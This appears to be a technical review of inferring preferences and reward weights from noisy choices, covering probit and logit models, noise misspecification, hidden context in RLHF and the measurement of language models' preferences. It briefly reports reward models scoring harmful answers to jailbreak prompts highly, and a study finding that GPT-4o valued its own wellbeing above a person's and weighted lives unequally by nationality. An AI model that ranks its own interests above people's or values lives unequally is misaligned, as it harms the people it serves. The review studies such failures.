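They then fixed δ at 1 and varied σ from 0.01 to 5. The most common choice stopped being the best option when σ was a little above 1, while the estimated weights still identified the best option at considerably higher noise levels. The estimated weights eventually failed too, because the balanced option's share approaches 10.2 per cent as σ grows, whatever w* is. The most common choice failed at the same σ with 250 agents as with 1,000, but the estimated weights were more reliable at high noise with 1,000. In all these tests, the observer knew the correct form of the noise.

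### Whether different best options can produce the same choices

Noothigattu and colleagues also report a negative result. They state in Lemma 4.2 that, for every continuous noise distribution that is independent and identical across the weights, some decision problem has two weight vectors with different best policies but identical distributions of choices. From this they derive a theorem that no algorithm can outperform the average teacher in the worst case, even with unlimited data. The lemma surprised them, and they write that they "spent significant effort trying to prove the opposite result". The lemma conflicts with the one-to-one result for noise with full support, which includes Gaussian noise.

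Their proof, in Appendix F, starts with two features and three actions, which are half-size versions of the balanced and lopsided options. With w* = (v, v), some value of δ gives each action a share of exactly one third, although the balanced action is best. For Gaussian noise with σ = 1, they set v to about 0.545, and the required δ is about 2.27. The proof then adds two more features:

a = (0.5, 0.5, −δ/2, 1)

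b = (1, −δ/2, 0.5, 0.5)

c = (−δ/2, 1, 1, −δ/2)

The weights (v, v, 0, 0) make a the best action, and (0, 0, v, v) make b the best. Appendix F argues that (v, v, 0, 0) discard the last two features, so the shares are still one third each. It applies the same reasoning to (0, 0, v, v) and concludes that the observer can't tell whether a or b is best.

The mistake is to overlook that the noise affects all four weights. Even when a group's average weight on the third feature is zero, an agent drawn from it still likes or dislikes that feature to some degree. With this noise, agents choose a, b and c about 40, 25 and 35 per cent of the time under the first weight vector, and 25, 40 and 35 per cent under the second. The observer can easily distinguish the two cases, and in each case the most common choice is the best action.

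No other example could rescue the lemma for Gaussian noise. Suppose two weight vectors, w_a and w_b, produce the same shares.

1. Give both the same noise draw η. Let x be the features of the option that is best under w_a + η, and y the features of the one that is best under w_b + η.
2. Since x is best in the first case and y in the second, (w_a + η) · (x − y) ≥ 0 and (w_b + η) · (y − x) ≥ 0. Adding these gives (w_a − w_b) · (x − y) ≥ 0 for every draw.
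3. Equal shares mean that x and y have the same average, so the left side of the last inequality averages zero over the draws. A quantity that is never negative and averages zero must be zero in almost every draw.
4. Both inequalities in step 2 must then be equalities, which means that x and y tie. Options with different features almost never tie under continuous noise, so x and y are the same option in almost every draw.
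5. Gaussian draws are sometimes very close to zero, and the picks then match the best options under w_a and w_b themselves. Those best options must therefore be the same.

This argument holds, so the lemma is false as stated, and the worst-case theorem fails for Gaussian noise. An observer who knows the noise distribution and sees enough agents can always identify the best policy. The same is true for any continuous noise that can fall arbitrarily close to zero, such as uniform noise between −1 and 1. The lemma can hold for noise that stays away from zero. If the noise always adds between 10 and 11 to the weight of the only feature, for example, every agent picks the option with more of that feature, whether w* is 1 or −1. The version Noothigattu and colleagues published in 2021 repeats the lemma and the theorem, and its publication page lists no correction.

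The error also affects their proposed test for whether the best option is identifiable. The observer re-estimates the weights under the constraint that a different option is better, and checks whether the new weights fit equally well. With exact shares and Gaussian noise, they never do. With limited data, the test is still useful, because the drop in fit measures how strongly the choices favour the apparent best option.

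### From single menus to policies

The five-step argument also covers sequential problems if each policy is treated as an option and its feature expectations as that option's features. The cross-entropy method is impractical for these problems because even a 10 × 10 grid with four actions has 4¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10⁶⁰. Noothigattu and colleagues call it "very difficult" to relax their assumptions and say they know of no existing work that applies directly to the general problem.

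Berthet and colleagues' method of averaging the solutions of perturbed problems can avoid this problem. Here the solver finds the best policy for given weights, and the observer adjusts w until the predicted average feature expectations match the teachers'. Feature matching uses the same data but copies the teachers' average behaviour, including the effects of their noise. An observer who has recovered w* can instead follow the best policy for w*. The drawback is that the observer must solve a planning problem for every draw of the noise.

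Observing several agents can help even when they all have the same reward. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this case for experts with softmax policies who act in different environments or have different discount factors. Two experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when a matrix built from their transition probabilities and discount factors has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. The observer can check this condition without seeing any behaviour. But if part of the state changes independently of everything else, as the weather does, no number of experts is enough to identify an unrestricted reward.

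### Inferring buyers' tastes from their purchases

Birge, Li and Sun (2022), in *Learning from Stochastically Revealed Preference*, bring scattered weights into inverse optimisation. Each customer has a utility uᵢ for each of n products and chooses the quantities xᵢ, between 0 and 1, that solve

maximise u · x subject to a · x ≤ b

where a is the vector of prices and b is the budget. The customer buys the products with the highest utility per unit of price until the money runs out, taking a fraction of the last one if necessary, and skips any with negative utility. The observer sees the prices, budget and purchases of T customers and tries to infer how utilities vary among them.

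Each purchase narrows the customer's utilities to a region. If two products cost 1 each and the budget is 1, a customer who buys the first must have u₁ > u₂. If the first product costs 0.5 and the budget is 0.5, the customer could otherwise have bought only half of the second product, so the same purchase shows only that u₁ > u₂/2. When utilities vary, the regions may have no vector in common, so the observer has to fit a distribution.

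Purchases don't depend on the length of u, so Birge and colleagues set it to 1 and assume that the direction follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution. This is what remains of a Gaussian distribution with equal, independent variances after restricting it to vectors of length 1. Its density is proportional to

exp(κ μ · u)

where μ is the mean direction and κ measures how tightly the customers cluster around it. (The paper prints a minus sign in the exponent, but μ is the mean direction only with a plus.) With κ = 10, customers typically deviate from μ by roughly 18 degrees in each perpendicular direction, about as much as Gaussian weights would if w* were 3.2σ long. The pair μ and κ therefore plays the same role as the direction and length of w*/σ. The match isn't exact, because the directions of unrestricted Gaussian weights follow a slightly different distribution.

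The likelihood of a purchase is the probability that u falls in the corresponding region, which has no simple formula. Birge and colleagues therefore sample from the posterior distribution instead of maximising the likelihood. They start with a uniform prior over directions and over a known range of κ, and repeat three steps:

1. Make a small random change to the current μ and κ.
2. Estimate the likelihood of all the purchases under the new values by simulation.
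3. Accept the new values if they raise the posterior density. Otherwise, accept them with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old one.

Birge and colleagues prove that the posterior concentrates on parameters that predict nearly the right distribution of purchases, within an error that shrinks almost as fast as 1/√T. The parameters themselves converge at the same rate if any change in them causes at least a proportional change in the distribution of purchases. Whether this condition holds depends on how much prices and budgets vary. In simulations with five products, they found support for it.

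Another result bounds the distance between the best bundle under a μ drawn from the posterior and the best bundle under the true μ. With five products, 10,000 customers and κ known to be below 10, the bound is about 74, which is uninformative because no two bundles can be more than 2.24 apart. The bound also can't hold in general, because it ignores near-ties. If two bundles are almost equally good under the true μ, a sample of any given size may be too small to show which is better.

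The experiments used 1,000 sampling steps and averaged the results over 20 trials, with κ drawn between 1 and 10. The table shows accuracy, apparently the share of the best possible utility under the true μ that the predicted bundle achieves. (The printed formula gives the share lost.)

| Prices and budgets | 3 products | 5 products | 10 products | 25 products |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prices anywhere from 1 to 2, any budget from 1 to n | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.8% | 59.9% |
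| Prices of 1 or 2, whole-number budgets | 99.9% | 99.3% | 96.9% | 56.9% |
| All prices 1, whole-number budgets | 99.9% | 94.8% | 92.6% | 68.5% |

This measure is lenient towards near-ties, and it doesn't show how accurately the method recovered μ or κ. Birge and colleagues attribute the drop at 25 products to inaccurate sampling, but suspect the problem also gets inherently harder with more products. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since 1,000 small random steps may be too few to explore 25 dimensions. Birge and colleagues suggest that an observer who controls prices and budgets could study a few products at a time.

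Birge and colleagues also consider customers who all share one utility vector, apart from a small fraction whose utilities can be anything. They estimate the shared vector by searching for the one consistent with the most purchases. When a tenth of the customers were exceptions and there were three or five products, the estimated vector explained new purchases 96.7 to 99.9 per cent as often as the true one. With 25 products, this fell to 55.7 to 63.1 per cent.

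This rule is unsuitable for Gaussian scatter because it can favour the wrong weights, just as trusting the most common choice can. On the menu with δ = 0.5, weights that favour a lopsided option are consistent with 38.8 per cent of the choices, while w* is consistent with 22.4 per cent.

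## What happens when the noise model is wrong

Most of the estimators described so far assume the observer knows the noise distribution. If the observer is wrong about it, more data won't correct the resulting error. The error ranges from a weight vector whose length is slightly wrong to one that reverses the agents' preferences.

### The wrong curve

Fitting a logit to choices with Gaussian noise does little harm. Cramer (2005), in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, simulated 100 data sets of 3,000 choices, each with two independent Gaussian features whose true weights were 1, and fitted a logit to each data set. With logistic noise, the average estimate was 1.005. Gaussian noise of the same variance lowered it to 0.956, and noise that could take only two values lowered it to 0.835. The average effect of a feature on the choice probability hardly changed,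 from 0.128 with logistic noise to 0.126 with Gaussian noise and 0.121 with two-valued noise.

Cramer gave all the noise distributions the same variance. Otherwise, the usual difference in scale between logit and probit weights would add to these errors.

Leaving out a feature has a similar effect if the feature is independent of the others, because its contribution to utility becomes extra noise. When Cramer dropped one of the two features, the estimated weight of the other fell from 1.000 to 0.664, but its average effect on the choice probability stayed at 0.129. Two groups with the same weights on the recorded features can therefore have different estimates if one group responds more to something the observer didn't record. The problem is worse if the omitted feature varies with a recorded one, because the recorded feature's estimated weight then also reflects the effect of the omitted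 feature.

Cramer's two features play identical roles, so both weights shrink by the same factor and their direction stays correct. In the running example, the direction is slightly wrong. An observer who assumes Gumbel noise estimates a ratio w₁/w₂ of 1.79 instead of 2, an error of 2.6 degrees. If the noise is Gaussian but a clerk records one answer in twenty wrongly, A appears to win 73.4 per cent of the time and (1, 1) appears to win 93.5 per cent. A probit observer then estimates the weights as (1.51, 0.63), which gives a ratio of 2.41 and an error of 4 degrees.

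### When the direction survives

For some distributions of the features, the observer recovers the exact direction with almost any curve. Brillinger showed in 1977 and 1982 that ordinary least squares does this when the features are normally distributed. Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, extended the result to a large class of estimators that includes the probit and the logit. For choices between pairs, with feature difference d, their conditions amount to the following:

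- The agent's choice depends on the features only through w · d.
- The observer minimises a loss that is convex in the fitted score b · d, and the expected loss has a proper minimum.
- Among menus with the same w · d, the average of b · d is a linear function of w · d, for every vector b.

Gaussian feature differences satisfy the last condition, as do other distributions with elliptical contours.

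The proof uses only Jensen's inequality. Suppose the feature differences average zero, as they do when the order of the two options is random, and take any candidate weights b. Group the menus that have the same w · d and the same outcome. Because the loss is convex, its average within a group is at least the loss at the group's average score b · d. By the last condition, that average score is c(w · d), with the same constant c in every group. The weights cw therefore fit at least as well as b, so the best fit is a multiple of w.

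The clerk's mistakes meet the first condition, because the recorded choice still depends only on w · d. If the feature differences were Gaussian, these mistakes would not change the recovered direction of the weights. They cause an error in the running example only because it has two menus. An observer who designs the menus can protect the recovered direction from such mistakes by drawing the feature differences from a Gaussian distribution.

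Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, calculated how far off least squares can be when the average features at a given score are not a linear function of that score. In their example, two features are spread evenly over a square from −1 to 1, and the true weights are (1, 1/3). When the score is close to zero, the second feature averages zero and the first accounts for the whole score. A score near its maximum of 4/3 is possible only if both features are close to 1, so the relationship is not linear. The least squares weights can point up to 12.5 degrees away from the true weights if the choice probability never falls as the score rises. If the probability can rise and fall arbitrarily with the score, the largest error in their table is 58.1 degrees.

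The 12.5-degree error arises when an agent chooses at random until the utility gap exceeds half its largest possible value, then becomes steadily more reliable as the gap widens. For this agent, least squares gives a weight ratio of 1.67, when the true ratio is 3. Normal and logistic curves are both much closer to a straight line than this agent's choice curve, so mistaking one for the other causes a far smaller error.

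Ruud (1983), in *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, gave conditions for menus of more than two options. Cramer notes that Ruud conceded one of his assumptions was "too restrictive to be generally applicable". When such conditions fail, a logit fitted to data from another model can give weight to features the agent ignores and no weight to features it cares about (Kubkowski and Mielniczuk, 2016).

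Some researchers who doubt their model report "robust" standard errors. Guggisberg (2018), in *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, argues that this has little justification in choice models, because a wrong model usually makes the estimate converge to the wrong value. The robust standard error then correctly measures how much the estimate varies around that wrong value.

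### Noise that depends on the options

A more serious error arises when some menus are noisier than others. People may find it harder to judge a complicated option than a simple one, for example. Suppose that option noise has σ = 1 when the agent compares A with B, but σ = 2 when it compares (1, 1) with (0, 0). The agent still picks A 76.0 per cent of the time, but now picks (1, 1) only 85.6 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes σ = 1 throughout calculates

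w₁ − w₂ = 1 and w₁ + w₂ = 1.5

which gives the weights (1.25, 0.25). The first weight now appears to be five times the second, when it is only twice as large. If σ were 4 on the second menu, the estimate would be (0.875, −0.125), and the observer would conclude that the agent dislikes the second feature.

The probit measures utility gaps in units of noise, so gaps from menus with different noise levels aren't comparable. Combining them distorts the direction of the recovered weights. An observer who knows what makes the noise larger can include that factor in the model, as the weight-noise formula does. Otherwise, the observer needs a method that doesn't use the size of the choice shares.

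Manski proposed one in 1975. If the noise difference has a median of zero on every menu, the agent picks the better option more than half the time, however large the noise is and whatever its shape. The maximum score estimator therefore looks for the weights that agree with the most choices:

maximise the number of choices i with w · dᵢ > 0

Again, dᵢ is the feature difference between the picked and rejected options. The inequalities are the same as in the noise-free model, but the observer satisfies as many as possible instead of all of them. The method works for pairs, but on longer menus it can favour the wrong option, as with the balanced and lopsided options.

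The method recovers only the direction of the weights, so it cannot predict how often the agent will choose each option. It also needs menus whose options are close in utility. With only the two menus above, the observer learns that w₁ exceeds w₂ and that w₁ + w₂ is positive, which leaves a quarter of all directions possible. If the feature differences vary continuously around zero, the estimate converges to the true direction.

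Choosing the weights that predict the most choices correctly converges slowly. Suppose the candidate weights are off by a small angle δ. They disagree with the true weights about the better option on only a small share of menus, roughly proportional to δ. The agent is nearly indifferent on those menus, so it picks the better option more than half the time by a margin that is also proportional to δ. The candidate weights' expected share of correct predictions is therefore lower than the true weights' by about δ², while chance variation in n choices changes this gap by about √(δ/n). The observer can't reliably detect the error unless δ² exceeds √(δ/n), which requires δ to be larger than about n^(−1/3).

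Halving the maximum score estimator's error takes eight times as many choices, compared with four for the probit. Kim and Pollard showed in 1990 that the error also isn't normally distributed in large samples, so the usual standard errors are invalid. In 1992, Horowitz replaced the estimator's count of correctly predicted choices, which jumps as the weights change, with a smooth function. This restores the normal distribution and improves precision under additional smoothness assumptions.

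### Hidden groups

The median condition can fail when agents have different preferences and the observer pools their choices. Suppose the noise in the utility difference has a standard deviation of 1. For 75 per cent of agents, A is better than B by 0.5, and for the other 25 per cent, B is better than A by 2. The average utility of B is higher by 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.125. But the share of choices that go to A is

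0.75 Φ(0.5) + 0.25 Φ(−2) = 0.519 + 0.006 = 52.4%

A probit observer concludes that A is better by 0.06. The minority cares four times as strongly, but the strength of its preference hardly affects the choices, because an agent that already picks B 98 per cent of the time can't pick it much more often. If the minority preferred B by 20 instead of 2, agents would still choose A 51.9 per cent of the time, even though B would be better by more than 4 on average.

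This could not happen if the weights followed a Gaussian distribution around a common vector, because the majority's choice in each pair would then agree with the average. It happens here because the disagreement is lopsided. Comparing averages also assumes that all the agents have the same amount of noise. An agent's choices show its utility gap only relative to its own noise, so the minority might care no more than the majority and simply choose more consistently.

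The problem matters in practice because developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a program uses the comparisons to fit a score to each answer, usually with the logit model, and the chatbot learns to give answers with high scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything that affects the comparisons but isn't an input to the fitted model, such as who made them, hidden context. In one of its examples, most users of a college-admissions chatbot have high incomes and prefer not to read about grants for poorer students. The chatbot learns to leave out the grants, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need them.

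Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a logit fitted to such data ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats another. The result assumes that every pair appears equally often and that each option has its own free score. At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins then equals its actual number. An option with a higher score has more predicted wins against every opponent, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by wins. A small penalty on large scores, which keeps them finite, doesn't change the ranking. The estimator that Wang and colleagues analysed for Thurstone's model also matches wins, so it produces the same ranking.

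The Borda count can misrank options even when the majority in every pair prefers the option with the higher average utility. Suppose the average utilities rank A above B and B above C, and that A beats B in 51 per cent of comparisons and C in 60 per cent, while B beats C in 90 per cent. All three majorities match the average utilities, but A wins 55.5 per cent of its comparisons on average and B wins 69.5 per cent, so the logit ranks B first.

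The logit still orders the options correctly by average utility if each option's utility varies around its average with independent noise of the same distribution, and that noise can produce small differences. Independent Gaussian noise on each option meets these conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, without such a restriction, no method can always recover the order of the average utilities from comparisons. Suppose agents choose without noise, and 75 per cent of them prefer A by 0.5. The votes are the same whether the other 25 per cent prefer B by 1 or by 2, but the average favours A in the first case and B in the second.

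### Detecting disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose fitting a distribution of utilities to each option instead of a single score. In one version, option a has a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a), and the probability that a beats b is

Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) )

A Thurstonian model gives each option its own Gaussian utility. A second version estimates a probability for each of several fixed utility levels. A large spread in an option's utility suggests that people disagree about it or judge it by different standards.

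They tested the method on comparisons of chatbot answers that Anthropic had collected. People had chosen the more helpful answer in half the data and the less harmful one in the other half. They measured how much of the variation in utility came from differences between the options' means. In the Gaussian version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 when they combined the two without labels. In the other version, the shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The lower share for the combined data revealed, in both versions, that it mixed two standards.

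The researchers then tested the models on "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. The table shows how often each model, trained on the combined data, scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it agreed with people about which answer to a harmless question was more helpful. In the cautious rows, an answer's score is the bottom percentile of its utility distribution.

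| Model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single score (standard) | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Gaussian utilities | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Gaussian utilities, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed utility levels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed utility levels, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes entirely from cautious scoring, since without it both new models did worse than the standard one. Caution suits this problem because a helpful but dangerous answer has a wide spread of utilities. But caution doesn't recover the average utility. In the example with 75 and 25 per cent of agents, a Gaussian model for the two options must still give A the higher mean, because A wins more than half the time.

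### The sign estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, try to recover the average weights directly. They first explain that if the feature differences are Gaussian, the standard method, a logit fitted to everyone's choices, recovers the direction of a weighted average of the agents' weight vectors. Each agent counts in proportion to the average variance of its choices, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking the first option, so the agents surest of their preferences count least. On the pair above, the variance is 0.21 for a member of the majority, who picks A 69 per cent of the time, and 0.02 for a member of the minority, who picks it 2 per cent of the time.

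The sign estimator replaces the logit's loss with the number of choices that the fitted utilities fail to predict, which is Manski's criterion applied to a population. It assumes that the agents' utilities are symmetric around their average, so that deviations in opposite directions are equally common. The option with the higher average utility then wins more than half of the comparisons. Gaussian noise satisfies this assumption, but the 75/25 population doesn't, and the sign estimator would also rank A first there.

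For linear utilities, Aouad and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the direction of the average weights at the rate n^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors. The result requires feature differences to vary continuously around zero, along with other regularity conditions. Earlier methods that allow equally general differences between agents converge more slowly as the number of features grows. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation to the count and gradually make it steeper during training.

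Aouad and colleagues ran their experiment on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. They summarised these answers for the language model GPT-4o-mini, which then gave the probability that the person would prefer one chatbot response to another, for 43,834 pairs of responses. They fitted a vector of 2,880 weights to each simulated person and treated the average of these vectors as the truth. They did not impose symmetry.

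With 200,000 comparisons, the standard logit's weights were about 63 degrees from the true average and the sign estimator's about 41 degrees. The fitted and true utilities disagreed about the better answer on about 13 per cent of pairs with the logit and under 8 per cent with the sign estimator. By the standards set out earlier, the sign estimator did well at choosing between answers but poorly at recovering weights, since 41 degrees is a large error. The test also used a language model's imitations of people, whose differences may be smaller or more regular than those between real people.

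An observer who knows which choices came from the same agent may be able to find the groups. In the example, a typical member of the majority would pick A about seven times in ten choices between A and B, while a member of the minority would almost never pick it. The observer could then estimate the two gaps separately and average them. Aouad and colleagues tested a method of this kind, which sorts people into groups and fits a logit to each group. With two groups it did better than a single logit but worse than the sign estimator, and its performance declined with three or five groups. Each person had contributed only five comparisons, which is little evidence for sorting them.

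### Systematic errors

Gaussian noise pushes an agent towards each option equally often, so its effects cancel over many choices, but the effects of mistakes that always go the same way do not. Suppose an agent with weights (2, 1) believes that every option has only half as much of the first feature as it actually has. The agent values A and B at 1 each, and picks each half the time. The observer concludes that the weights are (1, 1), and a probit with those weights predicts the agent's choices perfectly on every menu. But an observer who used those weights to choose for the agent would pick (0, 1.5), which is worth 1.5 to the agent, over A, which is worth 2.

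*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats the lapses as random noise may predict this person's behaviour well and still infer the wrong preferences. The paper therefore includes the mistakes in its model of the agent. The agent may have false beliefs, and it divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is its discount rate. Such an agent may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

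The agent looks for lunch on a small map. A naive agent sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and gives in to temptation. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would give in and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The observer starts with a prior over the agent's utilities, beliefs, discounting, noise level and type, and calculates which combinations best explain the agent's path.

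In one test, the agent went to the doughnut shop twice and took the long route to the café once. A model without time-inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. The richer model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. When Evans and colleagues showed the same paths to 50 people, 54 per cent thought the agent preferred the café, which is not statistically distinguishable from an even split in a sample that small. The agent also had no true preference to check the answers against, so the comparison shows only whether the model's inferences match people's.

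The other experiments give stronger evidence that people look for systematic explanations. When 120 people knew that the agent had accurate beliefs and had seen it go to the café before, they rated temptation as the best explanation for both the doughnut and the detour. Another 71 people without this information more often explained the agent's choices by false beliefs or simple preferences. The agent might have taken the long route to avoid temptation, or because it didn't know that a noodle shop on that route was closed.

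### Misjudging the noise level

An observer who models the agent as simply noisy must still choose a value for σ. A wrong σ doesn't affect the estimated direction of the weights if their length is free, but it matters when the observer has fixed the scale in advance. Suppose the observer knows that the weights are either (2, 1) or (1, 2), and sees the agent pick B over A once. With the correct σ of 1, that choice makes (1, 2) about three times as likely as (2, 1). With an assumed σ of 0.25, the same choice makes (1, 2) more than 400 times as likely, although an agent with weights (2, 1) picks B in 24 per cent of choices. With an assumed σ of 4, the ratio is only 1.3, so the observer learns slowly but does not become sure of the wrong answer.

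*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) reports the same asymmetry in sequential problems. Simulated people moved around a grid whose coloured cells had different rewards, and an observer chose among 1,000 possible reward functions. The observer learned from demonstrations, from comparisons of two paths, or from when the person stopped a robot. One version of the observer assumed a standard level of softmax noise. Another first estimated the level by having the person give five pieces of feedback under each of four known reward functions.

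When people were much noisier than the standard level, the fitted version led to much better decisions and did about as well as an observer who knew the true level. Assuming too much noise did far less damage than assuming too little. Ghosal and colleagues also argue that, if the person never makes a mistake, the true reward maximises the likelihood at any assumed noise level, but this isn't true in general. If an agent always picks A over B, a reward with a larger gap between them makes those picks more likely than the true reward does. The advice to assume too much noise when in doubt therefore rests on the simulations and the danger of overconfidence.

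In one study, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Fitting the noise level improved the rewards learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting helped most when the observer could choose which kind of feedback to request, because the observer then relied less on the unreliable demonstrations.

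### Can a richer model of the agent repair the inference?

One response to systematic errors is to model them, as Evans and colleagues do. Simulations by Ghosal and colleagues provide evidence that this can work. The simulated people paid too little attention to the future, focused on the most intense moment of an experience, or were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. An observer who knew the exact bias often did much better than one who only adjusted the noise level. Adjusting the noise level helped with the first two biases but not with optimism or pessimism.

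The observer rarely knows the exact bias, however, and may not be able to infer it from choices. An agent that perceives the first feature at half its true value chooses exactly like one with correct beliefs and half the weight on that feature. Adding the belief to the model lets the observer represent the truth, but the choices still determine only the product of the belief and the weight, so the estimate of each depends on the prior.

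An observer may be unable to identify the reward even when the noise model fits well. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who almost ignored the future, an ordinary softmax model matched their actions closely. But many different rewards matched about equally well, so the observer couldn't tell which was correct.

Extra information can separate beliefs from preferences. The observer could ask the agent how much of the first feature it thinks an option has, or watch it choose when it can't misjudge the feature. If the feature's apparent weight rises from 1 to 2 in those choices, the earlier choices reflected a false belief.

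### Testing the model

The simplest test is to predict choices on menus that the observer left out of the fit. In the example with unequal noise, the wrong weights (1.25, 0.25) reproduce the first two shares exactly and predict that the agent picks (1, 0) over (0, 0) 81 per cent of the time. If σ is 1 on that menu, the agent picks (1, 0) 92 per cent of the time, and 100 choices would usually reveal the difference.

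*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* develops a formal test for the family of one-score-per-item models that includes the probit and the logit. The procedure is as follows:

1. Split the comparisons of each pair into two halves.
2. Fit the scores to the first half and compute the predicted probability F that the first item of each pair wins.
3. In the second half, count the number of wins Z of the first item in k comparisons, and add up the following quantity over all pairs:

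   Z(Z − 1)/(k(k − 1)) − 2FZ/k + F²

4. Simulate many data sets from the model with random scores, and compute the same sum for each. Reject the model if the real sum is higher than 95 per cent of the simulated ones.

If the first item's true probability of winning is p, the quantity in step 3 averages (p − F)². The first term has its unusual form because the square of the observed share, Z²/k², averages more than p². Splitting the data keeps the fit from adapting to the same random variation that the test measures.

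When every pair of n items is compared k times, the smallest average departure from the model that the test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk), and no test can improve on this rate. Quadrupling k therefore halves the smallest detectable departure.

The paper applied the test to a public leaderboard on which people compare the answers of language models. It tested groups of the 5 to 21 language models that appeared most often in the data, using many random splits of the data for each group. For small groups, the normal and logistic curves both fitted well, and only about 10 per cent of the splits exceeded the threshold. Groups of about nine still fitted the Thurstone model, but with 21 language models, about 60 per cent of the splits exceeded the threshold. Since both curves failed together, switching between them would not help. A single score per language model may be too simple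 if, for instance, some are better at programming and others at writing, or if people favour whichever answer they see first.

A model can pass the test and still give the wrong weights. With only two options, every possible choice share has a utility gap that fits it, so the model passes on the 75/25 population by putting A ahead by 0.06. The model also passes on the agent that underestimates the first feature, regardless of the number of menus, because that agent's choices exactly follow a probit with weights (1, 1) instead of the true weights (2, 1).

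## Gaussian utilities fitted to the choices of language models

Researchers also use Gaussian utilities to measure what language models prefer. The language model is the agent, and its choices are its answers to questions about which of two outcomes it would rather have. The data are easy to collect because a researcher can repeat a question as often as necessary. But the answers can change with the order of the options or the wording of the question, so it is not obvious what the noise in the fitted utilities represents.

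### How the method works

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied the method to 23 language models and 500 outcomes. It has six steps:

1. Describe each outcome in a sentence, such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%".
2. Show the language model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and ask which state of the world it would prefer. It must answer with one letter.
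3. Ask repeatedly, usually ten times, and swap the order of the outcomes. The share of answers for each outcome, averaged over both orders, is the observed choice frequency.
4. Fit a Thurstonian model in which each outcome has its own mean utility and its own standard deviation.
5. Choose new pairs, ask about them and refit the model.
6. Use the fitted utilities to predict which outcome the language model prefers in pairs left out of the fit.

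Step 5 matters because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and asking ten times about each would take more than a million queries. Mazeika and colleagues start with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often. They then look for pairs whose fitted means are close and whose outcomes have had few comparisons. Like the information-gain rule for robots, this rule favours close choices, but it is simpler. It gave more accurate predictions than random selection for the same number of queries.

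### From outcomes to trade-offs

In terms of reward weights, each outcome is its own feature. The kayak's feature vector has a 1 in the kayak's position and 0 everywhere else, so the kayak's weight is its mean utility. The researcher doesn't have to guess which properties matter, but the fit gives no utility for an outcome that was not on the list. Two weights on shared features, by contrast, can be used to score any new option.

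Giving each outcome its own variance adds parameters, so a model of n outcomes has 2n − 2 free parameters after fixing the zero and the scale. Three outcomes give only three pairwise choice shares for four parameters, while five outcomes give ten shares for eight parameters. Separate variances also allow choice patterns that equal variances rule out. Suppose outcome x has mean 2 and standard deviation 3, while y and z have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5. Then y beats z 92 per cent of the time, but x beats z only 74 per cent of the time, even though x has a higher mean than y.

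To measure trade-offs, Mazeika and colleagues include different quantities of the same good, such as 10 or 1,000 lives saved in a given country. They fit a curve to the mean utilities of N units of good X:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Two quantities of different goods are worth the same when their curves give the same utility. If both curves have slope a, the exchange rate is exp((b₂ − b₁)/a) units of good 1 for each unit of good 2. For the language model GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan. GPT-4o's fitted utility was also higher for its own wellbeing than for that of a middle-class American.

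The scale of the noise cancels in this ratio, but dividing by the slope a makes the exchange rate sensitive to small errors when a is small. An error of 0.2 in b₂ − b₁ changes the rate by a factor of 1.5 if a is 0.5, and by a factor of 7.4 if a is 0.1. A language model that barely responds to the number of lives can therefore appear to value some nationalities far above others because of small differences in its answers. Mazeika and colleagues drop goods whose utilities fit the curve badly, but this doesn't rule out curves that fit well and are nearly flat.

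### Fit and scale

The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger language models. Larger models also had fewer preference cycles. The largest had them in under 1 per cent of sampled triples, compared with the 25 per cent that random answers would produce. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

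These results support a stable ranking, but they are weak evidence for Gaussian noise. Held-out accuracy measures only how often the fitted model predicts the chosen outcome, so a logit model with the same ranking would score just as well. If a language model answers every question the same way each time, the data are perfectly separated and determine only the order of the outcomes. The distances between them then depend on how the researcher fits the utilities. The researcher can still estimate trade-offs by varying the quantities finely enough, because the point where the preference switches gives the exchange rate.

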